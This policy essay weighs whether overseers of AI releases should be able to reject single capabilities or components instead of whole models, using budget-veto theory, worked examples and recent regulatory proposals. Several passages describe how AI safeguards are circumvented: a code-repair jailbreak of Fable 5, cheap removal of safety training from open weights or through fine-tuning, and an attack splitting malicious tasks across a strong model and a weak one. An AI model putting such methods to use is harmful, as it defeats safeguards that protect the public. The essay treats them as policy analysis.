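# Partial override of AI releases: rejecting specific capabilities or components without blocking the whole

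## The parts of an AI release and the ways to reject one

A partial override is a binding decision that rejects or limits one part of an AI release and lets the rest go ahead. It could come from any oversight body, meaning one with the power to stop or limit a release, such as a regulator, a government department, a company's board or a court. A release includes the model, the tools it can use, the safeguards around it and the terms on which people get access.

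Suppose an oversight body reviews a new model and objects only to its ability to find exploitable flaws in other people's software, not to its translation, tutoring or ordinary programming. If the body has a whole-release veto, meaning it can only approve or block the entire release, it must either accept the ability it objects to or block the others too. Some US governors avoid this problem with budget bills because they have an item veto, which lets them strike single provisions and sign the rest. But an AI model mostly isn't divided into separate items the way a budget bill is.

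### What a release consists of

One release from June 2026 contains most of the layers that an overseer might want to separate. According to its *System Card* (2026), the American developer Anthropic trained one large language model and released it in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

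Both configurations have the same weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests there, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes them open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a hosting developer can still do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Publication cannot be undone, and the developer loses all of these abilities for every downloaded copy.

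Trained behaviour is what the developer has taught the model to do and to refuse, and it is stored in the model's weights. It offers little protection once the weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

Safety classifiers are separate systems that detect and block certain requests or outputs. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. When one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request and the user gets a notice. Through the programming interface, the request fails by default and the response states the category of reason. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well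 as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

Tools and connectors let a model take actions such as browsing the web, running code, opening files and calling outside services. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes AI agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools. It classes withdrawing that access as a "soft stop" and revoking the system's identity and authorisations as a "hard stop". A model without its tools may still be able to explain how an attack works, but somebody else has to carry it out.

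Fine-tuning access lets customers retrain the model on their own examples, which can also undo its trained behaviour. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning interface, although the provider can at least detect such an attempt and cut off the customer.

The remaining layers determine who can use a model, where, and for what. An access tier offers the same model to a particular group of users with its own safeguards. Mythos 5 is one, and Anthropic is setting up another for vetted users with beneficial projects in biology. A developer can also offer a model only in some countries, and its usage policy can forbid particular uses or set requirements for risky ones.

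*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) placed each system at one of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examined systems component by component and distinguished making a component available from making it accessible. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but running it took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. A good chat interface makes a model accessible to people with no technical skill, including those who mean harm. An oversight body that looks only at the list of published components could therefore misjudge which of them matter. Cost is also an unreliable barrier, because small models distilled from DeepSeek's large reasoning model could already run on a personal computer.

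### Components and capabilities

Web access, memory, fine-tuning and downloadable weights are components. The company can switch them off or leave them out, and an inspector can check that it did. Finding software vulnerabilities is a capability, something the model can do whether or not a separate component provides it. There may be no switch for it, because finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same abilities as writing a good one. An order against a capability has to either demand a result (the model must not do this) or require a component that hinders it.

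Developers face the same distinction when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates control arguments from intrinsic ones. In an intrinsic argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. In a control argument, the system could cause serious harm, "but it is restricted from using those capabilities", so the developer must also claim that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to unlock the capability.

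Fable 5's safety relies on control. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though the company does not think such states are currently prioritising this. The safety-case paper classes trained refusals as intrinsic. That seems too generous, since researchers have cheaply removed them from open models, and a refusal that lasts only while the developer holds the weights is closer to a control.

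*CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model of continual AI regulation, splits the regulator's action into one action per component. A separate rule chooses each action using only that component's input, and the action changes only that component. The rules are independent by design, to make the model interpretable, and the paper does not claim that this independence follows from how interventions work. The regulator's actions change the AI system's configuration, which changes the probabilities of later behaviour but does not determine it. An overseer can therefore get the component change it ordered without getting the result it wanted.

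The same objection to a capability can lead to quite different changes in a release, as recently happened in China. The Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba instead withheld a component, the weights of its latest Qwen model. A regulator would need quite different tests to tell whether reducing the capability or withholding the weights was enough.

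### From a condition to a full block

An early attempt to list the options short of a shutdown came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, wanted developers to be ready for dangers that surface only after a model is in use, and sorted the possible responses into five categories:

- user-based restrictions, such as blocking some users or admitting only approved ones;
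- access frequency limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- capability or feature restrictions, such as filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take in at once, or ending fine-tuning;
- use case restrictions, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on web browsing;
- shutdown, from pulling a model off the market to destroying it.

Developers can combine these. A company might let outside auditors fine-tune the full model while ordinary users get a narrower version that they cannot fine-tune. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its cap on prompts, and users build autonomous agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

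Only some restrictions in the capability category amount to switching something off. Ending fine-tuning does, but the entry for removing a dangerous capability begins with the word "attempt". O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove its ability to produce them. They also leave out open models, for which they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable.

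They wrote their list for developers, so it leaves out an outside authority's mildest option, which is to approve a release on a condition. With that option added, the possible decisions for the model that finds flaws in software are roughly as follows.

| Decision | What the oversight body orders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The release may proceed if the developer does something further | Add a classifier for attack code and report its failures |
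| Limit on users | Only certain people may have the model or the capability | Admit security teams at banks and power companies, and nobody else |
| Reduction | The part stays, in a weaker form | Cap the number of programs a user can scan in a day |
| Removal of a part | The release proceeds without it | Ship without the code-running tool, or without downloadable weights |
| Suspension | The whole release stops for a time | Withdraw the model until an independent review is complete |
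| Full block | The release does not happen, or ends for good | Refuse approval, or recall the model permanently |

The first four can serve as partial overrides. Their order is only a rule of thumb, since a limit on users that excludes nearly everyone harms the public more than the loss of a minor tool. A limit can also become broader in practice. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

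### Who decides, and when

A developer can take most of these steps by itself. Anthropic chose to put the classifiers on Fable 5, and says it favoured robustness and coverage in order to launch sooner, leaving precision for later. A company can restore a feature it chose to withhold, but if an authority ordered the restriction, the company needs permission to lift it, and somebody has to decide what evidence would justify giving that permission. Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, define the access tiers and govern who gets into them.

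Requests fall somewhere between the two. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access, a binding order that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as unprecedented. The same month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* reports that officials approved them "customer by customer", and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The request limited OpenAI's customers much as an order would have, but the government had not shown that it could compel such a limit.

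Perez builds a legal theory around this gap between the ability to stop a system and the authority to stop it, and tries to measure the gap. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the coding depends on language models' judgement of what might have happened. They still suggest that in many cases a better means of stopping the system would not help, because nobody had clear authority to use the existing one.

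In European law, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model take mitigation measures, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to the model, but "mitigation measures" looks broad enough to reach a single feature. The Commission can request those measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding, so a partial override could come from the developer proposing which part to give up.

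The burden an order imposes depends on its timing. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes review before release, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. The regulator would authorise training, then agree with the developer on a set of "line item requirements" and an experiment to test each. A model that met them would receive a deployment card stating the legal conditions for its use. Despite their name, the line item requirements do not amount to an item veto, because the certificate covers the whole model and a single failure could hold up everything. If the scheme allows partial rejection at all, it does so through the conditions on the card.

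An order issued after release can be based on what users have done with a model, including things no tester thought of. But by then other companies have built products on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to harm these companies more than a targeted restriction would. It could break their applications, and in some industries they expect it to cause deaths. If the developer has published the weights, an order may come too late to recover the copies already in circulation.

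There are three main views on what power an oversight body should have. Some people think it should be able to reject the part it objects to and allow the rest, so that one danger doesn't deprive the public of everything else in the release. Others think it should judge the release as a whole, because they believe the parts depend on one another and a model with a part removed is a different product. A third group would give officials no power over individual features and leave those decisions to developers and their customers.

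## The case for rejecting parts of a release

The main argument for partial override is that vetoing a whole release is often too drastic, so an overseer will tolerate a good deal of harm before blocking a popular model.

Nobody seems to have argued for an item veto over AI releases under that name. This section therefore builds the case from an older theory about budgets and from related AI proposals, which mostly present partial powers as one tool among several.

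### Take it or leave it

In some US states, local voters approve school budgets by referendum but don't write them. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models what happens when one official, such as a school superintendent, has the sole right to propose a figure. This official is called the agenda setter. Voters can accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level that the setter does not control, such as last year's budget or zero.

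Each voter has an ideal budget, likes others less the further they are from it, and votes for any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback. The setter wants as large a budget as possible, perhaps from a sincere belief in the value of schools, and so proposes the largest one that a majority will accept.

A voter whose ideal school budget is $10 million, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to $12 million if the fallback is $8 million. If the fallback is zero, she will accept up to $20 million, because the alternative is to have no schools. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that if the fallback lies below the median voter's ideal, and the same tax rules apply throughout, lowering the fallback never reduces the budget that voters approve and may increase it. They conclude, paradoxically, that most voters could be better off if the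 setter could impose some tax without asking them, since rejecting a proposal would then no longer close the schools.

For AI releases, the developer is the setter, and an overseer who can veto only the whole release is the voter. The fallback is whatever people can use if the overseer refuses, which usually includes older models. The more the new model improves on that fallback, the more room the developer has to include an objectionable part without a veto.

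The comparison is imperfect because Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote and a setter who knows exactly what voters want. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. A real overseer can often refuse a release and invite a second attempt. If it tells the developer that the same model would pass without one feature, it has informally rejected that feature alone. This takes longer than a formal partial rejection, though, and the developer has to believe that the overseer will keep refusing the full version.

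### A release with four parts

Suppose a developer submits a model that can do four things, and the overseer has estimated the value and harm of each in the same units.

| Part | Value | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Web browsing | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Exploit writing | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Editing images of real people | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Whole release | 100 | 80 | 20 |

An overseer that can only approve or block the whole release will approve it, because approval yields 20 and blocking yields nothing, even though two of the four parts do more harm than good. If the overseer could reject those two parts, exploit writing and image editing, the public would get 60.

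Suppose exploit writing does 70 units of harm instead of 40. The whole release then nets −10, so the overseer should block it, and the public loses coding and web browsing. Rejecting only exploit writing would still yield 60. Without the power to do that, the public loses 40 units when the harm is 40 and the overseer approves the release, and 60 units when the harm is 70 and the overseer blocks it.

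With these figures, the overseer approves the whole release as long as exploit writing does less than 60 units of harm, because the two good parts have a net value of 60. The developer can therefore ship bad parts that do almost that much harm. This is the same advantage the superintendent had, with coding in place of schools.

On the same assumptions, an overseer with a partial override can never do worse than one without it. If a release has four parts, a partial override allows 16 combinations, including full release and no release, the only two options under a whole-release veto.

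Those assumptions are demanding. The parts must be independent, so that removing a model's ability to write exploits doesn't make it worse at ordinary coding. The overseer must know the harms, be able to compare them with the benefits, and want the best result for the public. The developer must also not react, for instance by bundling exploit writing with coding so that the overseer can't reject one without the other.

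### Proposals that come close

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress from the office of Rep. Trahan, contains the nearest thing to a partial override. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order "may apply to the whole or any part" of the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could limit the order to particular groups of people, purposes or channels of access, or make it apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid unvetted customers to use a model for writing exploits without restricting any other use.

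The bill would reserve this power for extreme dangers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which the model materially contributes in one of several listed ways, such as helping to develop a cyber weapon. Exploit writing might qualify, but editing images of real people almost certainly would not. In the example above, the Secretary could therefore raise the public's net benefit to 50, but not to 60. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July and went to committee. It was still there in early September.

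Other proposals partly overlap with this idea. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes that developers submit a list of the actions an agent may take by itself and a limit on how long it may run before a human steps in. A regulator would review both and decide whether to allow deployment. The regulator could presumably reject one action and approve the rest, although the paper does not describe this. Regulators can only approve part of a release if they can identify its parts, and under this proposal an agent is unfit for deployment if its list is too open-ended for anyone to check the individual actions.

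ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a licensing system and a regulator that could prohibit specific high-risk behaviours. That prohibition would apply to AI systems in general, whereas a partial override applies to one release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators who doubt a model's safety could require more tests, further training or stronger mitigations before authorising it. These conditions apply to the whole release, though a mitigation could mean disabling one part.

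*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a defined procedure to "prohibit, restrict, or pause" deployment in the most serious cases. It does not specify how narrowly officials could restrict a release. But the group also wants developers whose models have dangerous capabilities to add safeguards that keep those capabilities from being deployed. A model could then be released without some of its capabilities, which is close to what a partial override would achieve.

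### The advantages of a narrow order

Proportionality means that an authority should restrict people no more than its purpose requires. Someone who uses a model to build a payroll system does not add to the danger from exploit writing, but a full block takes the model away from her too. If exploit writing does 70 units of harm and provides 10 units of value, rejecting that capability alone prevents the harm and loses only those 10 units. A full block prevents the same harm but also loses the 60 units of value from coding and web browsing.

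The FRONTIER Act applies this principle to how orders are lifted. The Secretary would have to rescind an order "in whole or in part" to the extent that doing so would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Proportionality favours a narrow order only if it works. If users can easily restore the forbidden capability, a wider restriction may be the smallest one that works.

Partial rejection also lets an overseer act sooner, which matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the overseer must decide before it knows whether exploit writing will do 70 units of harm or none. Removing that capability gives up 10 units of value, so it is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds one in seven. Blocking the whole release gives up 60 units, so it is worthwhile only once the chance exceeds six in seven. An overseer that can reject a single capability can therefore act on much weaker evidence,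 and it loses less value in the meantime if the fear proves unfounded.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend that developers build the capacity to quickly restrict some or all of a model's functions, or access for some or all of its users, partly because a targeted option makes it easier to act as a precaution. A regulator whose only option is a shutdown also finds it harder to act as a precaution.

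A narrow order can take longer to write because someone has to identify the dangerous part and work out how to restrict it. The FRONTIER Act allows for this delay by letting the Secretary issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, without first identifying any corrective action. The developer could then apply to have the order lifted in part, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Even supporters of partial override therefore have reason to keep the power to block a whole release, since an overseer could stop everything on the first day and release the harmless parts as it learned more.

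An overseer that rejects one part of a release also has to say which part, so the developer has something specific to fix or dispute. A refusal without reasons can leave the developer unsure whether officials object to the model's abilities, its safeguards or its customers. But the law can also require clear reasons for blocking a whole release. The FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order, including a full suspension, to describe with reasonable particularity the practices behind the risk, set criteria for lifting the order, and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. A legislature could put the same duties on an overseer that could only veto whole releases.

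### When a threat is believable

A threat works only if its target believes the overseer would carry it out. In the original example, blocking the release would leave the public 20 units worse off, so a developer who has seen the same figures can ignore a threat to block. Removing only the exploit-writing feature would benefit the public by 30 units, so the developer should expect the overseer to do it and may prefer to take the feature out before submitting the model. The power to reject parts of a release could therefore improve many releases without the overseer having to use it.

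A threat to shut down a whole model also becomes less credible as people come to rely on that model. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been around long enough for many other products to depend on it. The researchers worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are deeply built into other people's software. Officials would feel much of the same pressure, but losing a single feature would usually disrupt fewer of those products.

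The argument is weaker for very dangerous parts. When exploit writing does 70 units of harm, the overseer's threat to block the whole release is believable too. A developer who expects a block will leave exploit writing out and submit the other three parts, which together net 50, and the overseer will approve them. A partial override adds only 10 more, by also removing image editing.

A partial override also makes it less risky for a developer to include a very harmful part, because the developer may lose only that part, whereas a whole-release veto puts the entire release at risk. The argument from credible threats is therefore strongest for parts that do real damage but not enough to get the whole release blocked, because a whole-release veto lets those parts through.

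### Anthropic's objection to a recall

Anthropic made a version of the proportionality argument in June 2026, when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the US restriction on foreign nationals. A US official confirmed the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

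Anthropic disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should be enough to recall a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, because two of its newest models were off the market. Its statement is also not enough to determine whether officials had grounds for a wider order, because the account of the flaw is its own and it said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic did not ask the government to reject only part of the release. A narrow order might have been hard to write, because the reported technique relied on code repair, which belongs to the most valuable part of the release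 in the example above.

In the same statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Two days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's commercial interest could lead it to oppose an order against its own product and to favour rules that burden its rivals more.

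Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists remedies a government agency could pursue: fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects its violations, and, in extreme cases, limits on access to and use of models already deployed. Those limits could work as partial overrides. A supporter of partial override would probably want them used before a case becomes extreme, since banning the next model can deprive the public of more than limiting one use of the current one.

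Under the framework, legislators could also restrain the agency by requiring it to go to court for any remedy or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second restraint, the agency could reject a feature only if there were a procedural failure, such as a missing report or an unqualified evaluator, or if the developer or an independent evaluator found that the models, as deployed with their safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

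## The case for judging the release as a whole

The opposite view is that an oversight body should approve or reject the complete system, because that is what people will use. Aviation works roughly this way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), in comparing possible licensing regimes for AI, notes that the type certificate the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for an aircraft covers its design and all its component parts. The FAA also certifies engines and propellers separately, but an aircraft assembled from approved parts still needs its own certificate.

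*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) applies this idea to AI most directly. It argues that AI governance has concentrated on describing models, and that regulators should instead authorise particular deployments. It proposes scoring a system's suitability for a given deployment on five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. A model could presumably pass as a tutor for schoolchildren and fail as the operator of a power station.

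### How approval regulation would work

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Certified Safe*, the aviation-based scheme with "line item requirements", divides this process into five phases for AI, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from each phase to the next.

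1. Ideation. The developer reports how much computing it plans to use for training. Only models above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations, go through the rest of the process. The two sides also discuss informally which features and capabilities the developer could show to be safe.
2. Before training. The developer applies for permission to train. The application describes the model, where the developer plans to deploy it, the training schedule, the safety and security measures, and how capable the model should be at various points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks these claims.
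3. Training. The developer tests the model at those points and compares the results with its predictions. The board can pause training if the model is far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the two sides write the requirements for deployment and plan an experiment for each.
4. Compliance. The developer runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy every requirement. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them.
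5. After deployment. The regulator and developer keep testing the model, and the developer reports harmful incidents. Inspectors can visit, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

In the fourth phase, the regulator judges the release as a whole. It can check each requirement as the evidence arrives, but it still reviews them all together at the end, because "safety must also be considered in ensemble". If the model fails a requirement, the developer may offer more evidence, change the model, or change the planned deployment.

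The scheme regulates the model but not the products that other companies build on it, so it does not quite cover the complete system. *Certified Safe* defends this choice by arguing that a thief could take a newly trained model before any product exists, and that rules for products would miss a developer's internal use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would introduce approval more gradually. Developers would at first only notify the government of large training runs, and in time each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches already do.

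### Third Way's question

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the US think tank Third Way, proposes a simpler system. An independent evaluator would test every new frontier model to answer one question: "Is this model safe to release?" A model that fails should not reach the public. The evaluator could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that now tests models only when developers volunteer them, or private auditors licensed by the government. CAISI would have easier access to classified information but would be more exposed to White House pressure. Private auditors might be more independent of politicians, but the companies they audit would pay them.

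Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act because it never requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. The bill's emergency orders, which can restrict part of a model, address a danger someone has already found.

Any decision to block or release a model would be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. This partly answers the complaint that a full block is too drastic, since the public would lose the good parts of a release only temporarily. But the memo sets no maximum length, and a time limit does little to answer the complaint if officials can renew the block indefinitely. Reversibility is also limited for open weights, because the regulator can't recall them once they are released.

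### Both proposals allow conditions

Neither proposal is purely a veto over the whole release. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* can restrict where the model is used and require outside monitoring, human oversight or a shutdown procedure, so a developer whose model fails a requirement for public release might get approval for a narrower group of users. One of the paper's example conditions targets a single capability. If tests during training suggest that the model will be able to browse the internet by itself, the regulator could require it to obey the files websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid.

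Sexton wants tiered releases in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first. This limits who can use the model, and it works as a partial override while the public waits.

So the two camps disagree less about conditions than it first appears, but they still disagree about whether an overseer can assess the parts separately, whether anyone must test the version that remains after a rejection, and who should design that version.

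### Danger from combinations

A web browser and the ability to read code are fairly harmless on their own, but a model with both can visit thousands of websites, read the code they send to visitors and look for weaknesses. An overseer who examined the two separately could approve each and miss the danger of combining them.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. They consider existing methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for such systems. Listing a harm beside each part, as in the four-part example, presupposes that this problem has been solved.

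In that example, coding and web browsing have net values of 50 and 10. If a release had only those two capabilities, and together they caused another 45 units of harm, an overseer who judged them one at a time would approve both and expect 60, but the public would get 15. Testing them together would reveal the problem. The best response would then be to remove browsing, which leaves 50. With a whole-release veto, the overseer could choose only between 15 and nothing. The danger of combinations is a good reason to test the whole system, but it doesn't require the overseer to accept or reject the whole system.

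Testing a whole release can also miss harm that comes from combining it with other models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks into subtasks and gave each to the model best suited to it. A strong, well-behaved model could do the difficult but innocent steps, while a weaker model with poor safeguards did the easy but malicious ones. Together, the two models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either did alone. A regulator could test the strong model as a complete system and never see it produce anything malicious. Removing its exploit-writing ability might not help much if the attacker needs the model only for innocent steps.

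Under the method in *Certified Safe*, the regulator writes requirements by listing the ways a model could cause harm. The paper itself warns that a model that passes every item may still be unsafe, because threats can interact. It says that writing an adequate list needs significant further work. The final review is meant to catch what the list misses, but the paper doesn't explain how reviewers would recognise an interaction that no experiment was designed to find.

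### The cost of taking a part out

Removing part of a system creates a new system, and the tests of the old one may no longer apply. The remaining parts may work less well, or users may find riskier substitutes for the missing one. *Certified Safe* advises against changing a model late in the process because any further fine-tuning would mean repeating a large, representative sample of the tests already done. It suggests that developers may prefer to change the deployment instead.

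That advice is a much weaker objection to removing a component, such as web access, than to removing a capability through retraining. Repeating tests may also be fairly cheap, since much of the cost is in designing them and many can run automatically. But a regulator that takes too long would undo much of the benefit. Sexton points out that developers release new models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

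When an overseer removes a forbidden part, the main drawback may be spillover loss, the value that permitted uses lose as a result. Removal is worthwhile only if the spillover loss, *s*, is less than the part's net harm, *h*. In the four-part example, exploit writing has a net harm of 30, so removing it is worthwhile only if the spillover loss is less than 30.

The table shows the public's net benefit at different levels of loss to coding. The overseer also removes image editing in every case.

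| Spillover loss to coding | Exploit writing removed | Exploit writing kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 |

If the loss is 35, the overseer should leave exploit writing in the release, even though it is harmful. An overseer who ignored the loss could do worse than one who could only approve or reject the whole release. Removing only exploit writing would give the public 15, compared with 20 from approving everything.

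Spillover loss does not by itself justify a whole-release veto, because an overseer who knows the size of the loss can decline to remove the part. At a loss of 35, the overseer would remove only image editing and get 30, which is still more than 20. The objection therefore depends on the overseer not knowing the size of the loss. A later section examines the evidence on whether real safeguards damage permitted uses this much.

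Testing the reduced version would help with that ignorance. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 50. The average loss is 35, so without a test the overseer should keep exploit writing and accept a result of 30. With a test, it could remove exploit writing if the loss is 20, for a result of 40, and keep it if the loss is 50, for a result of 30. The average result would rise from 30 to 35, so the test is worth up to 5 units.

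The objection is also weaker for very dangerous parts. If exploit writing does 70 units of harm, its net harm is 60, so removing it would be worthwhile even if coding lost its entire net value of 50. Spillover loss matters most for parts that do moderate harm, where the case for partial override is otherwise strongest.

### Who redesigns the product

A release with ten parts has 1,022 possible versions between full release and none. An overseer with partial powers has to choose among them, and the developer, its customers and its rivals all have reason to lobby for the version that suits them. If the overseer can only approve or block the whole release, the developer has to find an acceptable version after a block. The developer knows the system better and might find a solution officials would miss, such as limiting exploit writing to vetted security teams, which could prevent most of the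 harm without restricting other coding.

But the developer will look for the version that suits it best among those the overseer would accept, and that version may not be the best one for the public. The developer also has no reason to look for another version unless the overseer is willing to block the original, and in the four-part example the overseer is not.

A power to block only whole releases doesn't prevent favouritism either. Sexton complains that the order against Fable 5 followed no systematic evaluation. Another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety testing. Sexton asks in the memo whether a similar call about an OpenAI model would have led to the same kind of order. Partial powers would give officials more favours to grant, but this order raised suspicions of favouritism even though it took the whole model off the market.

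Approval regulation would also involve officials in design. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, they would discuss features with the developer before training begins and help plan the experiments. By the time the regulator decides, it may have influenced the product a good deal.

### When a veto becomes a negotiation

Supporters of partial override can reply that a whole-release veto often becomes an informal partial veto when the overseer invites the developer to try again. Something similar happened with Fable 5, when Anthropic and the government negotiated its return to the market. *Certified Safe* includes the same step in its fourth phase, which lets a developer change a model that fails a requirement.

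Where this happens, people who favour judging the whole have to concede that officials are rejecting parts anyway. They can still say that the developer proposes the changes, but not that a veto keeps government out of product design. They also have to defend the informality, because a private understanding may lack the published reasons and route of appeal that can come with a formal partial order. Sexton, who wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable, objects that the administration lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining its decision or saying what had made the model safe.

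Supporters of judging the release as a whole can still insist on testing the whole revised system before the public gets it. A law on partial override could require the same test, so this is more a condition on using the power than a reason to withhold it. The condition is easy to meet before launch. Once a model is in use, the overseer must either leave the dangerous part running during the tests, suspend the whole model, or remove the part first and test afterwards. *Certified Safe* accepts a version of the last option: when a developer retrains a deployed model to fix a safety problem, the model generally stays available while the regulator checks the change.

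## The case against official control over features

Some people don't want officials to have the power to block whole models or individual features, because they don't trust officials to choose which ones the public may have. Few of them want AI to go unregulated. They would let the government test models, advise developers, set rules for companies or punish harm afterwards, but leave each release decision to the developer.

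### Arbitrary power

The most detailed argument that official control would give the government arbitrary power comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Cato analyst Londoño (2026) argues that if an agency can decide when a model is safe enough, politicians and the industry will both try to capture the agency. He expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to express themselves.

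Londoño's main example is the June order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He writes that no public standard defined a dangerous model, that the government relied on verbal evidence, and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the order lifted. He also considers drug-style approval deeply flawed for AI, but he thinks the White House's approach may be worse, because an agency acting under a statute would at least have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals.

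That order formally limited users, so it was closer to a partial override than to a full block. Narrow powers may even be easier to abuse. Blocking a popular model would anger all its users, but forbidding only its coding feature, which provides 60 of the 100 units of value in the four-part example, could do the company much of the same damage while looking moderate. Critics have a similar worry about governors who use selective vetoes as leverage.

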